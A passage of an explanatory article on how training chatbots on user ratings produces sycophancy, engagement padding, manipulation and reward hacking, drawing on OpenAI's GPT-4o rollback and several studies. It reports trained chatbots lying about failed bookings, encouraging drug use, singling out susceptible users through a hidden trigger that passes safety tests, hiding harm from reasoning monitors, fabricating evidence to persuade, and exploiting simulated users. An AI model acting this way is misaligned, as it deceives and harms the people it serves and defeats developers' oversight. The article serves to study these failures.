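Combining changes could also explain how each one passed its own test. Suppose that an honest reply leads a flattering one by 0.30 points, and that three changes each move 0.12 points towards flattery. With any one of them, the honest reply still wins by 0.18. With all three, the flattering reply wins by 0.06. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI has published none that would show whether this happened.)

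### Good test results and a bad feeling

OpenAI checked the model in four ways. Its automatic tests of ability, personality and usefulness generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced staff tried out the model by hand. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small share of users in a live test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used the product.

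None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had built such a test in 2022. The live test was a poor substitute because it counted much the same reactions that training had rewarded. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings by flattering users would do well in it.

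According to OpenAI, some staff who tried the model said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and the company went ahead because users in the live test liked the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts can both be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but they give different impressions of how much the company knew.

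Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that, according to four employees, users in the live test preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it each day. By then, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. So the company probably chose HH partly because it raised engagement, but this doesn't mean that training rewarded return visits. As far as the published accounts go, OpenAI used thumbs in training and return visits in deciding which model to release.

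Users' choices had shaped GPT-4o well before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal, describes a training method called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained on which one they picked. People who worked on the model told the newspaper that early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, which one of them called a "'wow' bump". Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

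### What is known about the cause

OpenAI has confirmed that it added a reward based on thumbs, that live tests came out well, that some testers had doubts, and that the released model was sycophantic. The figures on daily return, the details of LUPO and the internal warnings come from employees, most of whom spoke anonymously. The claim that the thumbs reward caused the flattery is an inference. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams examining HH identified the "culprit" as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, which is a firmer conclusion than OpenAI has stated publicly. Neither account mentions a version trained without that reward, or gives a sycophancy score for the model before and after the update.

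The thumbs reward is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that included GG. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else had already made the model flattering, and the training on side-by-side choices is an obvious candidate. But in its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, so the April reward may have been a new use of data that was already part of the training.

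Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases shouldn't be attributed to the April update alone, because HH was the default for only a few days and the crises were spread over months. OpenAI and others say it's still unclear how much the chatbot contributed.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives better evidence about a later problem, why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Users could select a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI had trained the model with an added reward for playing it well. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the personality reward tended to score replies that mentioned the creatures higher than replies to the same task that didn't.

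As mentions of creatures became more common in Nerdy replies during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in other replies, even though only Nerdy replies could earn the reward. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own replies as training examples helped the habit spread. It eventually dropped the reward and filtered the training data. Similarly, restricting Meta's heart reward to its own prompts wouldn't necessarily have confined the goodbyes to replies to those prompts.

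A similar audit could have compared flattering and candid replies to the same message to see which the thumbs reward scored higher, and by how much. OpenAI may have done this internally, but it has published nothing like it for GPT-4o.

### After the rollback

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if live tests looked good. It also promised to take hands-on testing more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Its first statement had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities. In August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company had "changed how we use feedback", but didn't explain how. OpenAI later told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted training to keep users' feedback from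 having too much influence.

The best-documented repair is another added reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score to train GPT-5, which came out that August. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early live tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less for paying users.

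These are large drops, and the live figures matter most because they come from real conversations. But OpenAI doesn't explain how much the measure used for testing differs from the one used in training. If they are similar, GPT-5 may have learned partly to avoid the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects. The drops are also relative to that summer's GPT-4o, so they don't measure how sycophantic HH was.

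Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman called for "better use of user signals" and for the top place on LM Arena. OpenAI told Schechner and colleagues that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

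Some of this demand for warmth reflects real differences between users, and one default tone can't suit all of them. Users of OpenAI's later models can choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust the warmth. Fortune (2026) links these options to complaints from people attached to GPT-4o. With such settings, users can ask for warmth directly instead of having the preference inferred from their thumbs ratings. But the developer can't tell from the settings whether a warm reply is honest.

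In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for mental health. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI took real conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last reply and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI describes this as a check for disallowed content, but the same method could count flattery or needless farewells before a release. The method replaces only the last reply, so it would miss a chatbot that changes the course of a whole conversation.

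In March 2026 ChatGPT had the opposite habit to Meta's chatbot. Users complained that GPT-5.3 Instant ended its replies with teasers for the next one. According to the news site Particle.news, OpenAI promised in its release notes to reduce endings such as "you'll never believe". Some users suspected that the teasers were meant to increase engagement, which is possible, but nothing published connects them to a particular reward. When the model launched earlier that month, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) said that the model reflected users' feedback on things like tone and conversational flow, which benchmarks don't always capture.

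### When a longer conversation is the goal

In 2023 Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, lengthened conversations on purpose. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep chatting after a reply. The chatbot wrote several replies and the app showed the one with the highest score, without retraining the chatbot. In a 30-day test with new users, conversations became 23.6% longer, and the share of users still active on day 30 rose by 12.1%. A second reward model, which predicted whether the user would accept a reply without asking for another version, lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. A third, which predicted both, lengthened conversations by 16.8% and raised retention by 30.3%.

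People open an app like Chai to chat, so length was a reasonable goal, and a companion that keeps people talking isn't necessarily hacking its reward. But Irvine and colleagues wanted long conversations partly as a sign that users would come back. The reward for length did only half as well at bringing users back as the reward for acceptable replies, so some of the extra length evidently wasn't worth much even to Chai. The difference between the two results is about twice its standard error, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

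*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar tension in records of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. The tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer of them, and those with the most sessions had shorter ones. Long sessions may have tired people out, or some people may simply prefer one long chat to many short ones, but the records can't show which explanation is right.

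For a general assistant, longer conversations are usually worse. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that "less time in the product is a sign it worked", and it began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. Someone who wants to understand a lab result is better off getting the explanation in two turns than in ten. An assistant that spreads the same explanation over ten turns because that earns more reward is hacking the reward, even if the user stays to the end.

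The same assistant may also need a longer conversation when the user is upset or hasn't explained the problem. In one of Meta's examples, a user is having a bad day. The original chatbot ends by asking, "What's on your mind?" The heart-trained one leaves the question out and offers a list of resources. Dropping a routine "How can I help you further?" after solving a problem would save the user time, but here the question was part of the help. A developer can't tell these cases apart by counting turns or follow-up questions, and would have to check whether the user got what they came for.

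OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are harder to inflate with padding than the length of one conversation, but flattery can apparently raise them, since users in the live test came back to HH more often. Heavy use also isn't clearly good for people. In 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already lonely or unwell may have turned to it more.

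## Training on approval from users who can be manipulated

Rewarding a chatbot for thumbs-up ratings can teach it to give bad advice when some users approve of it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, first posted five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the ratings of simulated users. The chatbot learned to lie about bookings and to encourage drug use. When only 2% of users would approve of such encouragement, it learned to identify those users.

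### Four settings and a training loop

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 conversation openings across four settings. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

| Setting | The user's situation | Average rating before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels drawn to a harmful habit and wants approval for it | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | 2.91 | 8.28 |
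| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping medicine | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | Asks for an opinion in words that give away the user's own | 6.76 | 9.62 |

In each round of training, the chatbot held thousands of conversations. Training treated the highest-rated 1/16 as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated 1/16 as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), uses single replies labelled good or bad, the form in which products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It made replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. The updated chatbot then held the conversations for the next round.

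Repetition matters because a reply that leans slightly towards what the user wants to hear can get a thumbs-up, and the next round of training then starts from a slightly more indulgent chatbot, a feedback loop that Amazon's film recommender did not have.

The chatbot developed harmful habits within a few rounds, although the starting model had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all conversations, apart from some where users wanted advice. In a therapy conversation, a chef who had once overdosed asked about taking heroin before a critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea. In an advice conversation, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of medicine wouldn't make a huge difference. In political conversations, it agreed with users however extreme their views were. A separate judge model classified most of the behaviour, so the evidence of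 harm doesn't depend on the ratings.

After a booking failed, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other cases it asked for more details as if nothing had happened, or questioned whether the user really wanted to go. The chatbot was told not to give ticket details after an error, but also that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned it. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

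Most of this differs from how the curiosity study's tutor steered its students. In therapy talk, the rating model's prompt stated what the user wanted, for example that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", and the chatbot learned to identify and satisfy that wish. The advice setting comes closer to changing the user. Users start out undecided, another model predicts whether the conversation has led them to act, and those who do act report a good experience and tend to rate the next reply highly. In this setting, harmful acts always turn out well, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

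### Two users in a hundred

Most people with a gambling problem would probably rather have help than encouragement. In a further experiment on therapy talk, only a small share of users were susceptible, meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. The others wanted the chatbot to talk them out of the habit. Each conversation began with notes about the user, much like those kept by a commercial chatbot's memory feature. The notes described the susceptible users as trusting or dependent and the others as independent.

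Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in those users and to behave properly with the rest. Williams and colleagues illustrated this with two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and his wife. Both versions sent the chatbot the same message and differed only in their character traits. The chatbot offered to help the independent Mateo explore the causes of his anger, but advised the suggestible one to yell more often.

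| Chatbot | Rating from susceptible users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained on susceptible users only | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% susceptible users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

With this 2% mix, the average rating over all users would rise from 6.74 to 7.13, and almost nine-tenths of the rise would come from the users the chatbot treated well. A developer watching the average would see a modest, general improvement.

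The chatbot could learn to target susceptible users even when its notes didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were susceptible. In one version, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others, and the chatbot learned to use this even faster. In other versions, it had no notes and the two groups' opening messages were identical or hard to tell apart, so it had to identify susceptible users from their next message. It then gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

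The ratings in the table suggest why a chatbot would need better clues when susceptible users are rare. Switching from the original style to the harmful one gains 4.31 points with a susceptible user and loses 5.37 with anyone else. If $p$ is the probability that the user is susceptible, the switch pays when

$$4.31\,p > 5.37\,(1-p), \qquad\text{that is, when } p > 0.55$$

If half of the users are susceptible, even a weak clue is enough to raise $p$ past this point. If only 2% are susceptible, the clue must be about 61 times as common among them as among other users. The notes in the 2% experiment could supply a clue that strong, but a single ambiguous message probably couldn't. The danger is therefore greatest for a chatbot that remembers its users or talks with them for a long time.

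### A harmful chatbot with ordinary safety scores

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
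| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

On these tests, the chatbot that singled out susceptible users scored as safe as the original, and the one that misled people about their health scored slightly safer. The test questions don't come with notes about a dependent user, so they never trigger the behaviour. Ordinary training on feedback had produced what security researchers call a backdoor, a hidden behaviour with a trigger, which they usually assume an attacker planted. In an earlier version of the paper, Williams and colleagues (2024) add that users could unintentionally create such triggers through their ratings.

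Testing on a representative sample of users would help only a little. If every reply to the susceptible 2% were harmful and every other reply were fine, the chatbot would still pass the test in 98% of conversations.

The habits also spread to topics not used in training. The chatbot trained on advice had never practised bookings, yet it learned to lie about them, and its average rating there rose from 2.91 to 7.68. The public tests didn't measure this kind of lying. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an evaluation of leading models, likewise found that a model's rank for manipulation in one task didn't carry over to others. A developer has a better chance of catching the problem by reading training conversations separately for different kinds of user. Outside testers can't do this because they don't have the data.

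### Safety data and a veto

One attempted remedy was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the chatbot still learned most of the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The examples did lower its test scores for sycophancy in answers to 0.06 and for toxicity to 0.04, both less than half the original model's. This is worse than having no effect, because a developer would take the lower scores as proof that the remedy had worked.

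Another safeguard was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. Williams and colleagues tried four versions: a plain instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was reliable or clearly the best.

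In therapy talk and politics, the veto model removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. This is probably because the remaining conversations differed in how indulgent they were. Suppose the veto removes everything above 2 on a five-point scale of harm, and replies at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 get ratings of 4, 5 and 6. Training then uses the replies at 2.0 as good examples and those at 1.0 as bad ones. No single example is alarming, but together they teach the chatbot that more indulgence is better, without showing any limit.

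In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. The original model mentioned a technical problem, the chatbot trained without a veto made up ticket details, and the one trained with a veto suggested trying a shorter film before committing to a pass. The veto model had information showing that the booking had failed, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, but it often failed to block such replies. Users who decide not to go may never learn that the booking failed, which they would discover on arrival if they had been given a false booking.

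### Harmful advice with kind reasons

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. They had not done this during training, so nothing had rewarded it for reasoning in a particular way. With a susceptible user who was thinking of going back to methamphetamine, the chatbot wrote that the drug would help him keep his job and planned to avoid mentioning the negative consequences. When the notes about the same man described him as open to alternatives, it planned to warn him about relapse.

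Openly hostile reasoning was rare. The chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when the facts contradicted this. In one test, the notes included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug, yet only one of 20 responses advised against it. In another, the chatbot reversed the warning and wrote that the doctors expected him to die without the drug. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what people already want to do.

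The examples call for some caution because the prompt told the chatbot to keep asking itself why it wanted its goals, which may have led it to write down motives that had no effect on its replies. They still count against relying on a monitor that searches the written reasoning for an intention to harm, since it would mostly find expressions of concern.

### When a conversation changes what the user wants

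So far the users' wishes have mostly stayed fixed. If a chatbot can change them, it's no longer obvious what a good rating means. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this with a model in which the person's way of judging, $\theta$, can change from turn to turn. A conversation of $H$ turns then has several possible scores, depending on whose judgement counts:

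$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t) \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t) \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t)$$

These judge every action by the person's initial preferences, by the preferences of the moment, and by the final ones.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob initially rates seeing a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he rates each further one at +100. Three turns of conspiracy theories score −300 by his initial preferences, 300 by his final ones, and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by the preferences he holds at each turn. If showing him nothing scores 0, a system that maximises the sum of his ratings at each turn will convert him whenever the conversation lasts more than two turns. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences. If the person's long-run average rating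 is higher after changing from one set to the other than it could ever be without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation is closest to the standard of final preferences, and so, in their reading, is ordinary training on human comparisons, because the judge looks back at a finished reply. This standard rewards converting Bob even in a single turn. They compare eight standards in all:

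| Whose judgement counts | Why it appeals | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Whoever lives through the moment judges it | Often rewards changing the person |
| The person at the end | People may judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier protest |
| The person at the start | Seems to remove any gain from changing minds | Holds people to views they might outgrow |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves room for natural growth | Gives no credit for helping people grow further |
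| The person at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Rules out manipulation | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person right after the next action | Removes the incentive to invest in a later change | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| The person with "correct" preferences, such as fully informed ones | Corrects for ignorance and bias | Someone has to decide which preferences are correct |
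| Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | Harms none of them | Often permits only doing nothing |

The curiosity study's grounded rewards follow the third of these standards. They penalize steering, but they would also penalize a tutor for helping a student who likes stories discover a love of experiments. Rewards based on initial preferences can even favor a change that the person comes to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that serves this ambition would persuade him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he became.

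Training on informed preferences is difficult because a developer can't observe what Bob would want if he had all the facts, and can't guess it without settling disputed questions about a good life. These preferences are appealing because a fully informed Bob presumably wouldn't choose to believe falsehoods. Carroll and colleagues also show that a system can serve the chosen preferences and still lead the person away from them, as the poet's assistant did.

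Developers can't tell from ratings alone whether a change in someone's preferences is acceptable. The ratings in the conspiracy theory example could be identical to those from a child who hates vegetables at first and then comes to love them, a change most parents would approve of. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each standard either permits influence people would object to or is too cautious to be practical, so developers will have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. Having chatbots plan only a short way ahead isn't a dependable substitute for that judgement, because the ones that lied about bookings and encouraged drug use learned from conversations of one or two turns.

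### Rewarding persuasion itself

Some developers will want a chatbot that changes minds, for instance to sell products or win votes. Their main reward is persuasion, which raises the question of how training affects behavior that the reward doesn't measure.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another model played the juror and output its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The reward was the final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each trial comes with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model can check for invented facts.

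With a juror who started at 10%, training increased the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points, out of a possible 90. Its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger gains, so lying wasn't the only way to win. But the reward didn't distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones, so training could favour whichever was easier to find.

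Some of the fabrications may not have been deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor whether its claims were true, later versions were worse at recognising the same false claims, and even worse when asked mid-argument. Teaching the model to detect fabrications didn't reliably make it more honest. The best compromise between persuasion and honesty came from combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few clean examples and a penalty for unacceptable methods.

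In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to win over simulated buyers, voters and readers. The share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The paper reports this as a 188.6% increase, which makes the change sound more dramatic than it is, but with about 1,000 test articles it is too large to be chance. Other increases are less certain. The share of the same model's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about nine products to fifteen, while its sales hardly improved. Across both models, two training methods and five measures of harm, 18 of 20 comparisons got worse. The two exceptions were the other model's social media posts, which became more accurate.

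In the largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. For some of the chatbots, a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations predicted how far each reply would shift the person's opinion. These chatbots wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect of open models, taking the smallest from about 6 points to about 9, but the average gain for commercial models was only 0.63 points. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate, apparently because they worked by increasing the number of factual claims. In one part of the study, more than a third of the change in opinion remained a month later.

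Giving the chatbot information about the person added only 0.43 points on average, but here too, a small average could include large effects on a few people. If personal information moved 2% of people by an extra 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by 0.4 points.

### Would real people approve?

In the therapy-talk experiment, Williams and colleagues wrote the susceptible users' approval into the prompt, so the chatbot didn't have to win them over. The obvious objection to simulated users, that language models give in more easily than people do, therefore doesn't quite apply. The experiment shows that training can teach a chatbot to target users who reward harmful encouragement, even if there are only a few, as long as it can recognise them. It can't show how many real people would reward such encouragement. In a product with a million rated conversations, a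 group that accounts for 2% of them would supply 20,000.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found some evidence of such approval in feedback from real users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users gave thumbs-ups at a higher rate than average to conversations flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower them in a way they might later regret. Some of these users may have wanted to leave a decision to someone else, but a developer who trained on those ratings would still reward such conversations.

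The objection is stronger for persuasion, where the simulated person does have to be persuaded. We can infer little about a human jury from an 86-point swing in a juror model, and the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured in people were much smaller. But some of what the models learn carries over. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a model trained to persuade one language model also became better at persuading two others. El and Zou showed people sales texts from before and after training, and people preferred the trained model's texts in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

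Making the simulated person harder to convince doesn't necessarily make the chatbot more honest. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against the stubborn one.

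## When the chatbot exploits the simulated user

Wei and colleagues chose how stubborn their simulated juror would be, but most simulated users also have habits that nobody chose. A chatbot in training may meet the same model in thousands of conversations. If that model gives hints when asked in a certain way, or accepts any answer that sounds confident, the chatbot can get more reward by exploiting those habits than by becoming more useful. The tutor in the curiosity study benefited in this way from students who went along with almost anything. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the researchers wrote the users' vulnerability into the prompt. A chatbot that learns to exploit a flaw in the simulation may do no better, or even do worse, when it talks to real people.

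### Easier than real customers

Developers usually simulate a user by telling an ordinary chatbot model to play one. Such models have learned to be clear, polite and helpful, and they stay that way in the role. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent must use tools and follow company rules. The agent was always GPT-5.5, and only the user changed. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three leading commercial models played the user. When two small models with no training for the role played the user, the success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users.

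Reward hacking starts when the simulated user's reactions change which behaviour earns more reward. An error of 20 points doesn't have to cause this. If simulated customers were easier for every agent by the same amount, training would still favour the better agent.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared simulated and real users' replies in real conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A GPT-based simulator, given the same conversations, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its response depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. It disputed 49% of mistaken challenges and 21% of correct ones, compared with 24% and 19% for people. A chatbot trained with this simulator would have its errors disputed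 far more often than it would with real users, and the replies would give little sign that it had contradicted the user. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude simulators responded to challenges and endorsements much as people did, so a developer has to measure this for each simulator.

Simulated users also rarely lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares them with real purchase outcomes and finds that they can't represent the particular customers whose willingness to buy declines. A tutor chatbot that stalls would benefit too, because a simulated student would rarely lose interest.

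### One customer at two temperatures

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of simulator hacking. It presents a method from Baidu and Tsinghua University for generating customer-service training tasks. Each task has a database with the company's rules built in, and the agent earns reward for bringing the database closer to the correct final state. The simulated user explains what it wants and answers questions but doesn't score the agent. The agent therefore can't raise its reward just by pleasing the user, but it can still benefit if the user reveals too much.

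The experiment varied the user's temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. If a model gives a possible next token the probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ the probability is proportional to

$$p_i^{1/T}$$

Suppose that at temperature 1 the user model picks one word 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so it picks the first word 98% of the time. Such a user gives nearly the same answer whenever the agent sends the same message, so a trick that works once will keep working.

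Zeng and colleagues trained two agents from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, at temperature 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. The agent with the predictable user earned more reward in training, and earned it sooner. They then tested the agents at intervals on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. With GPT-4.1 as the user, the first agent's score rose, peaked and fell. On retail tasks the peak came at around step 600 to 700, and a sharp decline followed. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, the same agent's score stayed high to the end. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 held steady or kept improving with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other. (The results for this comparison are curves, without a table of scores.)

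A predictable user makes the task easier to learn, so the higher training reward alone doesn't suggest a problem. The later decline is suspicious because it happened with only one of the two users. The comparison changed only the temperature, so it is decent evidence that randomness helped.

The curves don't show what the agent had learned. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it found phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. But the agent may just have overfitted to DeepSeek's way of giving information and handled GPT-4.1's poorly, which would produce the same curves. Reading the failed conversations could help distinguish the two explanations. GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so the curves don't show whether or when performance with real customers would have started to fall.

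Temperature also adds only limited variety. At temperature 1.0, a model that agrees to everything may vary its wording more but still agree to everything. Zeng and colleagues propose, as future work, using several different models as users, along with varied personas and interruptions. Auzina and colleagues' question-asking agent kept most of its success when other models answered its questions, but the answers were single words, which leave little room for a model's quirks.

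The same caution applies to the study's best-known result. Its main 32-billion-parameter agent, trained at temperature 1.0, succeeded on 79.5% of τ²-Bench tasks, up from 40.7% before training. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the user in both training and this test, and the temperature experiment shows that testing with the training simulator can miss simulator hacking completely.

### A user model that learned from people

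A developer can train the simulated user on what real users wrote. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They then tested the resulting assistants with people, which makes theirs the strongest study of any repair. They trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model instructed to act as a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

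In the human study, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. They chose the better reply at each turn, for at least five turns. The table shows these choices next to the 0-to-100 scores that language-model judges gave in simulated conversations.

| Test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-played user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
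|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-played user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with a new user model, fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People's preference over the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-played user raised the score by 20 points with that user, by 12 with the new one and by almost nothing with people. The 12-point gain suggests that tests with held-out simulators can be misleading. Such a test changes the user but may keep the same judges. Here the judges had also given the training reward, so the assistant may have learned what they score highly as well as how the simulated user behaves. The people did only writing tasks, which may also explain part of the difference.

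Simpler improvements to the role-played user helped somewhat. Suh and colleagues tried starting each conversation with a real user's message, and giving the simulated user a random trait such as impatience. On WildBench, a benchmark of real requests with different judges, the assistant trained with the plain role-played user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. The two changes raised the win rate to 59.9% and 61.3%, and the fine-tuned user raised it to 68.4%. Using a larger, newer model to play the user made no significant difference, but enlarging the fine-tuned user from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. Evidently, a more capable model doesn't act more like a typical user unless it has examples to learn from.

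### How small errors add up

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a bound on how misleading a simulated user can be. Let $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{sim}}$ be the average total reward that a given chatbot earns with real and simulated users over $H$ turns. If $\delta_i$ measures how differently the two users respond at turn $i$, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a turn, then

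$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

Early errors add more to the bound because they affect every later turn. If the error is $\delta$ at every turn, the sum is $28\delta$ for seven turns and $105\delta$ for fourteen, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the bound. The bound grows this fast only if every turn earns a reward. When only the end of the conversation earns a reward, as in the paper's experiments, the same reasoning gives a bound proportional to the length.

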